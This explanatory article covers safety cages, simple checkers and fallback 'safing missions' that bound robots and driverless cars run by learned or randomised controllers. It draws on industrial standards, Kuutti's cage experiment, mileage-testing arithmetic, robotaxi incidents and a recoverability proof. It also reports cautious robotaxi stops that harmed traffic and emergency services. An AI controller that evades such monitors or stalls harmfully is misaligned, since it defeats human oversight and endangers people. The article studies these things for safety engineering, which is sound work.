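# Safety cages and safing missions: limiting an unpredictable robot with a simple fallback

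## What a safety cage and a safing mission are

A safety cage is a simple mechanism, built separately from a robot's main controller, that keeps the robot within stated limits. A safing mission is a short manoeuvre that brings the robot to a safe condition when the main controller fails or the cage overrides it. Engineers use "safe" as a verb meaning to make a machine harmless. Both ideas matter most when the main controller is not fully predictable, either because it was produced by machine learning or because it makes random choices as it runs.

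The simplest example involves no machine learning. A welding arm on a factory line swings a heavy tool through several metres of space, fast enough to kill. A fence surrounds it, and a switch on the gate, called an interlock, stops the arm when the gate opens. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US workplace-safety agency wrote for its inspectors, fences and interlocked guards normally separate workers from the robot while it runs automatically, and in most circumstances the robot goes into a safe state when someone enters.

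An inspector of this cell checks the fence, the switch, the wiring from the switch to the motors, and the distance the arm travels before it halts. The inspector does not check the arm's program, and nobody has to prove it correct. If a bug sends the arm to the wrong corner, or a technician has rewritten the program overnight, the arm will ruin a car door, but the people outside the fence will be as safe as before. OSHA requires the same separation in its definition of a limiting device, the part that confines the arm's motion. The device must be "independent of the control program and the application programs".

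The fence does not prevent every accident. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, when people had good reason to be within the robot's reach because they were programming, testing or repairing it. A failing gripper can also throw a part at someone. And an interlock can stop a machine without keeping it stopped. ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, reports that an employee went into a robot cage to free a jammed arm. The interlocked gate turned the power sources off but did not lock them out. While freeing the arm, the employee tripped an electric eye, and the robot arm cycled, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease. The boundary failed to keep the robot still while a person was inside, and a better program would have done little to protect that employee.

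OSHA describes a different way to protect people who must work inside the fence with the power on. The robot moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or clenching it stops the robot.

### The terms, taken from the fenced cell

If a neural network replaces the arm's program, the fence and the gate protect people just as they did before. A safety cage works on this principle. The network is a *learned controller*, also called the doer: a complex main controller, trained or randomised, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The *safety envelope* is the explicit set of states or commands that the designers allow the robot. In the cell, it allows any motion inside the fence while the gate is shut and none while the gate is open. For a robot that moves among people, it might be a speed limit that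 depends on the distance to the nearest person. The *checker*, or monitor, is a simple, trusted component that passes or blocks the learned controller's commands. In the cell, a switch and a relay are enough. The *safety cage* is the envelope together with whatever enforces it, whether steel or software.

When the checker blocks a command, or the learned controller stops sending commands, a simpler *fallback controller* must bring the robot to rest. For the arm, this controller is little more than the brakes. Its task, called the safing mission, ends when the robot reaches a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain with acceptably low risk. Standards for automated vehicles call this a minimal risk condition. An arm at a standstill is usually in a safe state, although some stops cause harm themselves.

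A *recoverable state* is one from which the fallback controller can still reach a safe state without causing harm on the way. A robot may have left the recoverable states even though it has not yet harmed anyone. An arm at full speed may be in a recoverable state when a worker is two metres away, but it is not in one when the worker is twenty centimetres away. OSHA's definitions already account for the distance an arm travels before it stops. They place the edge of the arm's restricted space at the furthest point the arm can reach after the limiting device has tripped, not at the point where the device trips.

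An *integrity level* is a standard's grade for how rigorously a component must be developed, given the harm its failure could do. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of the international standard for robot cells requires a protective stop, the kind a gate switch triggers, and sets its default grade at performance level d or safety integrity level 2. The emergency stop, the red button, has a lower default of performance level c or safety integrity level 1, presumably because a design should not rely on someone pressing it in time. These grades apply to safety functions, so the part of the program that chooses where to weld needs no grade as long as no safety function relies on it.

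A *common-cause failure* is one event or mistake that disables two components assumed to fail independently, as when a coolant leak corrodes both of the redundant switches on a safety gate. A *false stop* is an intervention by the cage when the robot was in no danger. For example, a gate that rattles in a draught might halt the line twice a shift, and someone will eventually disable its switch by taping it down.

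The factory, like the fence, helps keep people away from the robot. The robot-cell standard from ISO (2025), the international standards body, covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. It does not cover household robots or service robots open to the public. A delivery robot or a car cannot take a fence with it, so its cage has to be software that moves with the machine and redraws the boundary as the surroundings change.

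Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, built a small cage of this kind for a simulated car following another on a highway. A neural network issues one number, from −1 for full braking to +1 for full throttle. The cage ignores how the network arrived at it. It calculates two quantities: the time the car would need to cover the gap to the vehicle in front, and the time until the two would collide at their present speeds. From these it sets a minimum amount of braking, and the car obeys whichever command is lower:

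*y* = min(*y*<sub>network</sub>, *y*<sub>cage</sub>)

If the network is already braking hard enough, the cage changes nothing. To test the cage, the team trained a deliberately weak network with a single layer of ten neurons. This network crashed six times in ten hours of driving without the cage and never crashed with it, and the cage's interventions totaled 14.4 seconds. The cage never intervened during ten hours of driving by a larger and better network, so it produced no false stops there. Kuutti and colleagues conclude that engineers can validate the network less strictly if they can validate the cage to a high standard. The experiment is modest evidence for this because it covered only one lane and one kind of collision, and the team had tuned the thresholds to prevent crashes with as few interventions as possible.

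### Why testing the whole robot cannot replace the cage

Testing alone cannot replace the cage, because proving a robot safe this way would take too long. Koopman and Wagner (2016) explain the problem in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. Aviation-style targets allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and showing that a machine meets such a target takes at least a billion hours of tests, or 114 years for a thousand vehicles running day and night.

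Their worked example uses a gentler target, the record of human taxi drivers. New York's 13,437 medallion taxis averaged 70,000 miles a year each, or 941 million miles together, and had seven critical crashes in 2015, meaning crashes with a death or serious injury. That is one per 134 million miles. If crashes arrive at random and independently at a rate λ per mile, the probability of driving *T* miles without one is

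*R*(*T*) = e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

To be 95% confident that a driverless car is at least as good as the taxis, its builder needs it to complete a crash-free distance that a car no better than the taxis would have only a 5% chance of completing. Setting *R*(*T*) to 0.05 gives *T* = 3.0/λ, or 401.4 million miles. For 99% confidence, the car needs 617.1 million miles. The whole taxi fleet would take about five months to cover 401 million miles, and a hundred test cars at the same pace per car would take 57 years.

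A good car can also fail the test. By the same formula, a car ten times safer than the taxis would still have about a one in four chance of a critical crash during those 401 million miles, and its builder would then have to test it for more miles. Koopman and Wagner call their figures optimistic. The formula applies only if the test miles resemble the miles the car will later drive and failures occur at random. But software faults occur in the particular situations that trigger them, and the test route may never include those situations.

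Ten years on, one company has driven distances of this order. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. This is strong evidence, but comparing it with the New York figure shows how much that figure depends on which crashes are counted. Waymo's results to March 2026 show a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, over roughly 220 million miles. Human drivers would therefore have had about 50 crashes, or one every 4.4 million miles, some thirty times the taxis' rate. The New York count must cover a much narrower class of crash. For harm as frequent as Waymo's benchmark, 13 million crash-free miles would give 95% confidence, a distance a large company can manage. The argument from mileage applies fully only to rarer and worse events.

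Waymo's evidence also could not have existed before the cars went into service, because it came from that service. It holds for the places where the cars drove, and analysts caution that the vehicles keep to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The builder of a new warehouse robot or farm vehicle has no such record when deciding whether to switch it on among people.

Simulation could greatly shorten testing, as Chambers (2016) argued forcefully in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a mailing-list reply to Koopman. He wrote that, with enough computing power, a test rig could show a vehicle's sensors a few hundred years' worth of pedestrians, buses and paper bags overnight. But Koopman and Wagner question in their slides whether simulated pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough, and the rig can include only the kinds of event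 that somebody thought to put in.

Many robots are also hard to test because they plan their movements with a randomised algorithm, which generates candidate paths at random and keeps the one with the best score. When testing the planner alone, an engineer can fix the random numbers and may get the same path twice. In the complete robot, small differences in the starting conditions change the result, and Koopman and Wagner report that it can take considerable effort to "trick" a robot into repeating a given behaviour. Passing a test therefore shows only how the robot behaved in that run.

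The other property, specific to learned controllers, is that their makers keep training them. Retraining can shift all of a network's internal weights at once, so a few new examples that cure one fault may alter its behaviour in unrelated situations. Any miles driven before retraining therefore tested only the old network. Kuutti and colleagues retrained their weak network on the cage's interventions, while the cage itself needed no retraining. They had to run another ten hours of tests to find that the number of interventions had fallen from 360 to 198.

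A deterministic controller always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. The weak network in Kuutti's experiment was deterministic. When the car ahead braked hard, which had never happened in the training data, the network began to slow and then accelerated into the collision, and it would do so every time given the same inputs. Determinism helps a tester reproduce a known fault, but it gives no assurance about inputs that nobody has tried. A planner that never repeats itself may be acceptable if every path it produces stays inside the envelope. The checker, however, should be deterministic and correct, and it has to be small enough for people to establish both.

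### Where the phrase "safing mission" comes from

Koopman and Wagner propose allocating all the safety requirements to the checker. The learned controller usually works but is sometimes unsafe, so the checker, which is conventional software, shuts it down when its output or the vehicle's state leaves the envelope. A failure of the learned controller then counts as a drivability problem rather than a safety problem. They report "significant success" with the method, including in an over-speed shutdown on an unmanned vehicle named APD, but give no figures. The Simplex architecture is an older, similar arrangement.

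Chambers recognised the idea of a safety cage from chemical plants of the 1970s. A process specialist, working apart from the team that built the control system, listed the reactor's unsafe states, and monitoring software took over when one of them occurred. Often the software only had to cut the power to the valves, and springs closed them. Chambers pointed out that a driverless car has no equally simple fallback. If its power is cut at speed, the heavy vehicle keeps rolling down the road with nobody steering it.

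A component is *fail-silent* if it gives no output after a fault, rather than a wrong one. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps performing a needed function after a fault, perhaps in reduced form. The whole fenced arm system can be fail-silent, because the arm stands still when it receives no commands. In a car, the learned controller and its checker can together be fail-silent, but the car as a whole must keep steering and braking until it stops. If no attentive driver can take over, other equipment on board must do this.

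The obvious way to do this is expensive because it requires a second complete self-driving system that can finish the journey. Koopman and Wagner proposed the safing mission as a way to avoid this expense. In their slides of April 2016, they tell the audience to think of the car's recovery as "a 'safing mission' like diverting an aircraft"; in the accompanying paper they call it a "failover mission". An airliner that loses a system over an ocean may have to fly for hours to reach a runway, and whatever keeps it in the air must last that long. A car needs only a few seconds to stop in its lane or reach the side of the road. Little else is likely to break in that time, and the fallback controller only has to stop the vehicle, so it can be much simpler and cheaper than the controller it replaces.

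In 2016, it was an open question whether a certifier should give credit for such a design. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, sets a component's integrity level partly by controllability, or how well the people involved could still avert the harm. A car without a driver may have no controllability, and Koopman and Wagner asked whether an independent emergency shutdown system could count in the driver's place. They thought it was "within reach" to design the vehicle so that existing software-safety methods would apply.

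The proposal rests on two claims. The first is that a simple boundary can contain a complex controller. The fenced cell supports this for a machine that stays in one place and a danger that a gate switch can detect, but on a public road the boundary depends on sensors that must first detect the people. The second claim is that certifying the boundary and the stop can replace certifying every component of the robot. This holds only if no uncertified component can defeat the boundary or the stop, whether by depriving the checker of sensor data, cutting power to the brakes, or putting the robot in a state where it can no longer stop in time.

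## Choosing the hazards to bound and the state to stop in

A safety cage bounds only the hazards its builder has written into the envelope, and overriding the robot helps only if the robot ends up in a better state than the one it left. The builder therefore has to decide which hazards to bound and what state the robot should stop in before calculating any limits.

### Hazards that a boundary can and cannot express

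A household robot that makes tea might have one arm on a wheeled base. Its builder lists the ways it could hurt someone and asks whether each danger depends only on a few quantities that a trusted sensor can measure, such as distance, speed or force. For each danger that does, the builder can write a limit that a simple checker can enforce.

| Hazard | Possible boundary | What the checker has to measure |
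|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes someone's face | A speed limit that falls as the person gets closer | Arm speed, distance to the nearest person |
| The gripper crushes a finger | A limit on gripping force | Force at the gripper |
| The arm reaches across a lit hob | A forbidden zone | Arm position |
| The robot pours boiling water over someone | No tilting of the kettle near a person | Kettle angle, positions of people |
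| The robot puts drain cleaner in the cup | None of this kind | What the liquid is |
| The robot hands hot tea to a toddler | None of this kind | Who is taking the cup, and what is in it |

Robot safety has traditionally dealt with the upper rows. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) lists collision avoidance and limits on joints and velocity as the usual concerns. *LEASH* (2026) points out that such methods cover only hazards that somebody can specify in advance as constraints on the robot's state, and that they ignore what an action means. They therefore don't prevent a robot from putting drain cleaner in a teacup. The arm moves slowly, grips gently and stays a metre from everyone, so the checker passes every command, and the harm comes later when someone drinks from the cup.

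A robot's skill at harmless tasks can readily carry over to harmful ones. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers took π0, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, trained it further on safe tasks only, and ran it on a real arm. They then gave it matching hazardous instructions, such as mixing cleaning products or inserting something into a power outlet, with 100 trials for each condition. On average the arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. Limits on speed and force would have made little difference, because the hazardous tasks called for much the same movements as the safe ones.

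Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, now also plan the actions of robots. Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges as it runs. In his example, a robot pours from a kettle with the same tilt, flow and trajectory whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

He is right about the kettle, but his general conclusion is too strong, and his own proposals do not fit it. Later in the article he asks for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and for a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. Together these form a safety cage. A foundation model adds hazards that the cage does not cover, but it does not weaken the limits that the cage enforces. If the cage holds an arm to 250 millimetres per second near people, the arm will hit a face no faster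 than that, whether the model misread the instruction or misjudged the distance.

*Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009) considers a robot that pours coffee over someone's head. The robot might mistake the space occupied by the head for the place where the cup should be, or its program might aim at the head. The two faults would need different fixes, but a rule against tilting a full pot within half a metre of any head would prevent the harm from both. A hand is harder to protect because it has to be close to the spout when a person is holding the cup, and a zone wide enough to protect it stops the robot from filling the cup. The builder can accept this and have the robot pour only into cups on a table. Physical limits often make a robot less useful in this way.

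Foundation models give builders another reason to keep the physical limits outside the model. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, reports that most of these models do not account for friction, torque limits or material properties, and typically cannot estimate how their mistaken actions will affect the surroundings. Their plans can make sense in words but be dangerous or impossible to carry out.

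Physical limits remove more of the total harm from some machines than from others. A strong, fast arm in a workshop is dangerous mainly because it can hit and crush people. A weak arm that sorts tablets for a patient can hardly bruise anyone, but it could kill the patient by putting the wrong tablet in the tray. Limiting only the arm's speed and force would not reduce that hazard, which is its worst.

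The builder can sometimes physically limit such a hazard by changing the robot's surroundings, so that the limit doesn't depend on what the model decides. A lock on the cupboard keeps the drain cleaner out of reach, and a dispenser that releases one day's tablets at a time limits the size of an overdose.

Software can also turn some hazards that depend on what the objects are into boundaries while the robot works. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes an earlier method in which vision networks label the objects in a scene, a language model infers from the labels which objects are hazardous, and the software turns each answer into a keep-out region that a conventional filter enforces. A full cup, for instance, might have to stay out of the space above a laptop. The language model sees only the labels, so a bottle that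 the vision networks failed to label gets no region. The paper's newer system gives the image itself to a model that handles both pictures and text. This model first decides whether to reject the task because its outcome could be irreversible. If it accepts the task, it proposes hazards for the controller to avoid. In both designs, the controller is more reliable at respecting a region than the model is at putting it in the right place.

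Makers can also train the model to refuse hazardous tasks. In *HazardArena*, further training on refusals cut hazardous completions from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed at 47.4%, so the arm had not simply become less capable. The result covers five families of task, and the paper warns that a low completion rate alone does not prove that the model recognised the danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) built test scenes from accounts of real injuries and trained models to reason explicitly about the physical limits of the robot they control. Either kind of training may greatly reduce the harm from hazards that the cage does not cover, but it cannot count as part of the cage, because it is part of the learned controller and the next round of training may undo it.

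*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for keeping the layers separate. A physical filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular context, and a model that reasons about context is too slow to enforce its conclusions in time to prevent a collision. For the builder, this means listing the hazards that the cage bounds separately from those it leaves to the learned controller, and claiming safety from the cage only for the hazards it bounds.

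### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power to its motors at once, and brakes or friction bring it to rest.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the machine under control, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the motors slow the machine under control, and the power stays on afterwards.

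A category 0 stop relies on the least equipment, so it still works after almost any fault, but nothing guides the machine as it comes to rest. A category 1 stop can keep an arm on its planned path, but it needs working motor drives until the arm is still. Builders therefore often add a timer that cuts the power even if the controlled stop fails. A category 2 stop needs the drives for as long as it lasts, and the standard does not accept it as an emergency stop.

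These categories describe how a machine comes to rest. Whether it is safe at rest depends on the machine and on where it is.

For a fixed arm in a fenced cell, standing still is normally safe if the gripper can hold its load without power and the arm cannot restart by itself. The jammed arm that injected an employee with grease could restart by itself.

If the same arm is pressing a person against a table, standing still prolongs the injury. Many arms have brakes that lock when the power goes off, so a category 0 stop keeps the person pinned. Backing away would relieve the pressure, but the controller needs accurate data on which direction is free, and the contact may mean that it lacks an accurate position for the person. If the drives still work, a better state is for the motors to support the arm's weight but otherwise yield, so that the person can push it aside. If the drives have failed,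 rescuers need a way to release the brakes by hand.

Stopping in a live lane is tolerable on a slow city street but dangerous on a motorway, where the next driver may not expect a stopped car. The standards call a car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal.

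An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by landing, and during the landing the right response can change within seconds. Some airliners block two braking aids, reverse thrust and the panels that spoil the wing's lift, until a switch in the landing gear detects enough weight on the wheels, because deploying them in the air could bring the aircraft down. In the 1993 Lufthansa landing accident in Warsaw, as Ladkin recounts, there was not enough weight on the wheels after touchdown, so the lift-spoiling panels did not deploy and the wheel brakes worked poorly. He suggests that if the pilots had known this, they could have applied full power and taken off again. This simple interlock enforced a sensible rule, but it contributed to the accident because the rule did not fit the situation.

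Spacecraft have a well-known safe state called safe mode. Mobility Engineering's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) describes it as the condition in which a spacecraft can do the least damage to itself while scientists on the ground use the data to diagnose the problem and work out a solution. The craft must stay running, warm and in radio contact, often for days, so some of its equipment has to be fail-operational. Waiting for instructions works well for a drifting spacecraft because it obstructs no one, but it works less well for a vehicle at a road junction, where stopping can block traffic.

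Unlike a fixed arm, a robot that walks on two legs stays upright only while its motors work. A category 0 stop makes it fall, dropping perhaps seventy kilograms of metal onto whatever or whoever is beside it. A category 2 stop keeps it standing, but its balance then depends on the sensors and software that may have caused the problem. The most promising choice is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches or sits down under control and then switches off. The robot still has to keep its balance for a few seconds, so the builder also has to consider what happens if it falls, and may have to keep people further away than the reach of its arms would require.

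Published standards offer little help with this decision. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration into working installations. According to *Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026), it is organised largely around the robot cell, and neither it nor the standard for driverless industrial trucks deals properly with falls, balance recovery or uneven ground. ISO was preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots", including those with two or four legs, but it was still a working draft in January 2026. Sharif has an interest in the new standards he calls for, because he founded a robot-safety company and argues for the software envelopes that such companies develop. However, he bases his claim about the gap on the standards' stated scope, and ISO's decision to start a new document supports it.

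### Stops that did harm

#### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body resisted the car's motion until one wheel began to spin, and the software then stopped the car because it was no longer moving properly. Otherwise, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

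Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision, and the car pulled over because the software had misclassified this one. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had classed a collision with a person in front of the car as a side impact. An outside engineering firm, whose findings Cruise later published, identified a second error: the map did not show that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to Koopman, the firm identified no hardware or software failure, so the design was inadequate.

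Pulling over was also the wrong choice under so much uncertainty, because moving by mistake meant dragging a person, while staying put by mistake would have blocked a lane. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could tell from the video that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving again.

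Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the earlier formula for crash-free miles, a test fleet would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. An engineer listing the possible states after a collision could have considered the case of a person under the car without any test driving.

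A simple boundary could have covered one hazard in the same crash. Several seconds before the impact, the pedestrian had walked across the taxi's lane on a crosswalk. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane, the car gained 8 miles per hour because a learned predictor forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The forecast was correct, and speeding up did not by itself cause the collision. But California's road rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a speed limit that applies while the crosswalk is occupied does not require a forecast of where the pedestrian will go.

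#### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for the answer before proceeding. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the day, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and added to the congestion.

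Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Not every stop happened at a dark signal. Requests began to rise well above their normal level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

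On an ordinary day, a single car that stops to request help before crossing a dark junction is being cautious and does little harm. That evening, one event led hundreds of cars to request help from the same small group of people, and the stops became harmful. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for the company's entire fleet, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections.

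Most of the harm fell on the emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections. A city supervisor claimed that stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation that had caused the power cut, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). In its filing, Waymo acknowledges two cases in which responders moved a car by hand but declines to speculate about the wider effect.

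CBS News attributes the stoppages partly to the loss of the mobile network, which neither of Waymo's written accounts mentions. Hiring more remote workers would help with a backlog of requests but not with a network outage. Waymo's remedy is to mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send fewer requests, and to alert its staff when requests rise suddenly. This should help in the next power cut, but it may not help if another kind of event makes every car uncertain at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, Koopman says that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

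A single car can do similar harm if it stops in the wrong place. In March 2026, a Waymo froze across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance had to reverse out and take another route, Futurism reports.

#### Wuhan and San Francisco, 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said that passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, another Reuters report, carried by The Standard. Some passengers had hesitated to leave their cars because of the heavy traffic.

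The police were still investigating the cause at the time. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published on the Chinese site ifeng a hundred days after the event, reports that the cars lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and that several following vehicles ran into them. The article does not say who established this, so it is weak evidence. If it is correct, stopping in the lane was the wrong choice even for a single car. Some of the cars were on ring roads, and a car that has lost only its data link can presumably still see and steer well enough to leave the traffic. Stopping simultaneously made matters worse because no one could quickly reach all the cars. A draft Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, would require cars to deal with poor communications using their own equipment.

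On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars were caught in holiday gridlock in San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge while idling and then blocked traffic for hours. Standing in traffic was harmless at first, but it did not stay a safe state, because waiting drained the batteries the cars needed to drive away. This could happen even if a car's information about its situation was correct. The mayor then asked the state for standards on how driverless cars should behave during emergencies and major events, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

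Waymo tried to act earlier during floods on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another was disabled elsewhere. There were far fewer obstructions than in December, although the events are too different for a fair comparison. Robots that leave the road while they can still drive themselves to a depot don't have to find a safe state during an emergency.

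### Ranking the safe states

No single safe state suits every situation a robot may face, so the builder needs several, ranked by preference.

1. Divide the robot's work into situations in which stopping has different consequences, such as carrying a load, touching a person, crossing a junction or driving at motorway speed.
2. For each situation, work out what happens if all power fails at that moment. This can occur whatever the builder prefers. If the result is intolerable, the robot needs brakes or backup power that will change it, or has to stay out of that situation.
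3. List the better states that the robot could reach. Beside each, write down everything it needs to get there and remain there, including battery charge, a data link and a person who answers. Cross out any state that depends on the part whose failure started the stop.
4. Rank the remaining states by the harm they could do to everyone affected, including people in the vehicles behind and those waiting for an ambulance. Then ask how bad each would be if the robot had misjudged its situation, and move down any state that a misjudgement would make disastrous.
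5. Imagine the whole fleet entering the same state in the same minute. If the robots would block the same streets or call on the same few people, add a state that avoids this.
6. Give every state in which the robot waits for help a time limit, and decide what follows when the limit expires and who may let the robot start again.

For a taxi on city streets, the ranking might begin with a parking space out of traffic, then the kerb, then a stop in the lane with hazard lights on. After a collision that may have involved a person, the car would stay where it is until a human has checked around and beneath it. If nobody answers in time, the car should stay put and call someone to the scene.

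## Calculating the safety envelope

The checker permits a command only if, after the robot has carried it out for one checking cycle, the fallback controller can still reach the builder's chosen safe state without causing harm on the way. A cycle is the time between the checker's decisions, often a tenth of a second or less. To apply this rule, the builder has to work out which states the fallback can recover from. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for a car on a straight road, but it can take a computer more than an hour for a robot that steers.

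### Why the rule keeps the robot safe

For the proof, a state counts as recoverable only if the fallback controller, taking over at once, would succeed whatever the surroundings do within the limits the builder has assumed. The set of recoverable states is *R*. Before each cycle, the checker calculates every state the robot could be in at the end of the cycle if it carried out the command. It permits the command if all of these states are in *R* and the robot can do no harm on the way to them.

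The proof is by induction. Suppose the robot is in *R* at the start of a cycle.

- If the checker permits the command, the robot does no harm during the cycle and ends it in *R*, so the same argument applies to the next cycle.
- If the checker refuses the command, the fallback takes over while the robot is still in *R* and, by the definition of *R*, reaches a safe state without harm.

A robot that starts in *R* therefore never does harm. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller picks its commands, so it still holds after the controller is retrained.

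Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the general form of this reasoning, which is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true through each round of control and motion, and implies safety. Here the invariant is that the robot is in *R*.

The proof also limits when the learned controller can regain control. Halfway through an emergency stop, a car may be able to stop in time only if it keeps braking. If the learned controller took over and the fallback then had to start again, with its usual delay, the car would hit the obstacle. The checker must therefore wait until the robot is back in *R* before returning control.

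All of this rests on assumptions, and the builder should write each one down with a number:

- **Dynamics:** how the robot moves in response to a command.
- **Braking:** the weakest deceleration the fallback may have to work with.
- **Delay:** the longest time that can pass before the brakes take effect.
- **Other people and vehicles:** the fastest or most awkward way they may move.
- **Measurement:** the largest error in the distances and speeds the checker receives.

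*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) makes similar assumptions for a learned controller that works from camera images. Its theorem requires object positions that are correct to within a known error, correct models of the motion and of the controller's options, a safe start, and at least one safe action in every state the robot reaches. The controller entered no unsafe state in four simulated environments. The paper calls these assumptions mild, which is fair for simple simulated scenes, but each one needs evidence when the robot works among people. The recoverability rule meets the last assumption, because starting the fallback is always a safe action in *R*.

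The numbers should describe the worst case, not the usual one. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that a designer cannot ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5%, since it may still happen during a long drive.

### An arm that must stop before a person reaches it

Take an arm moving at 1.0 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The arm needs 0.1 s to react, including the checking cycle, and 0.4 s to brake to a standstill. Touching a stationary arm does no harm in this example, so the arm only has to stop before the two meet. Three distances add up:

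- The person walks for the whole 0.5 s: 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.
- The arm keeps its speed while reacting: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m.
- The arm brakes evenly from 1.0 m/s to zero, at an average of 0.5 m/s: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m.

The arm must start to react when the person is 1.1 m away, not counting any allowance for reach and measurement error. The person covers more than two thirds of that distance, so the arm's stopping time matters more than its stopping distance.

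A slower arm stops sooner and can let the person come closer. If it always brakes at the same 2.5 m/s², the calculation gives a speed limit that depends on distance:

| Arm's speed | Person's travel | Arm's travel while reacting | Arm's braking distance | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.58 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.36 m |

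The speed in the first column is the highest the arm could reach by the end of the cycle. If the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and the learned controller commands it to speed up, the checker has to use the higher speed.

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a hazard to place a light curtain or scanner. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula of the 2024 edition:

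*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*T* is the response time of the whole system, and *K* is 1.6 m/s for walking or 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm. The other two terms are allowances, mainly for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it reacts. An outstretched arm can add most of a metre. The walking speed may replace the hand speed only at separations above half a metre, so the last row of the table should use 2.0 m/s, which raises the separation from 0.36 m to 0.44 m.

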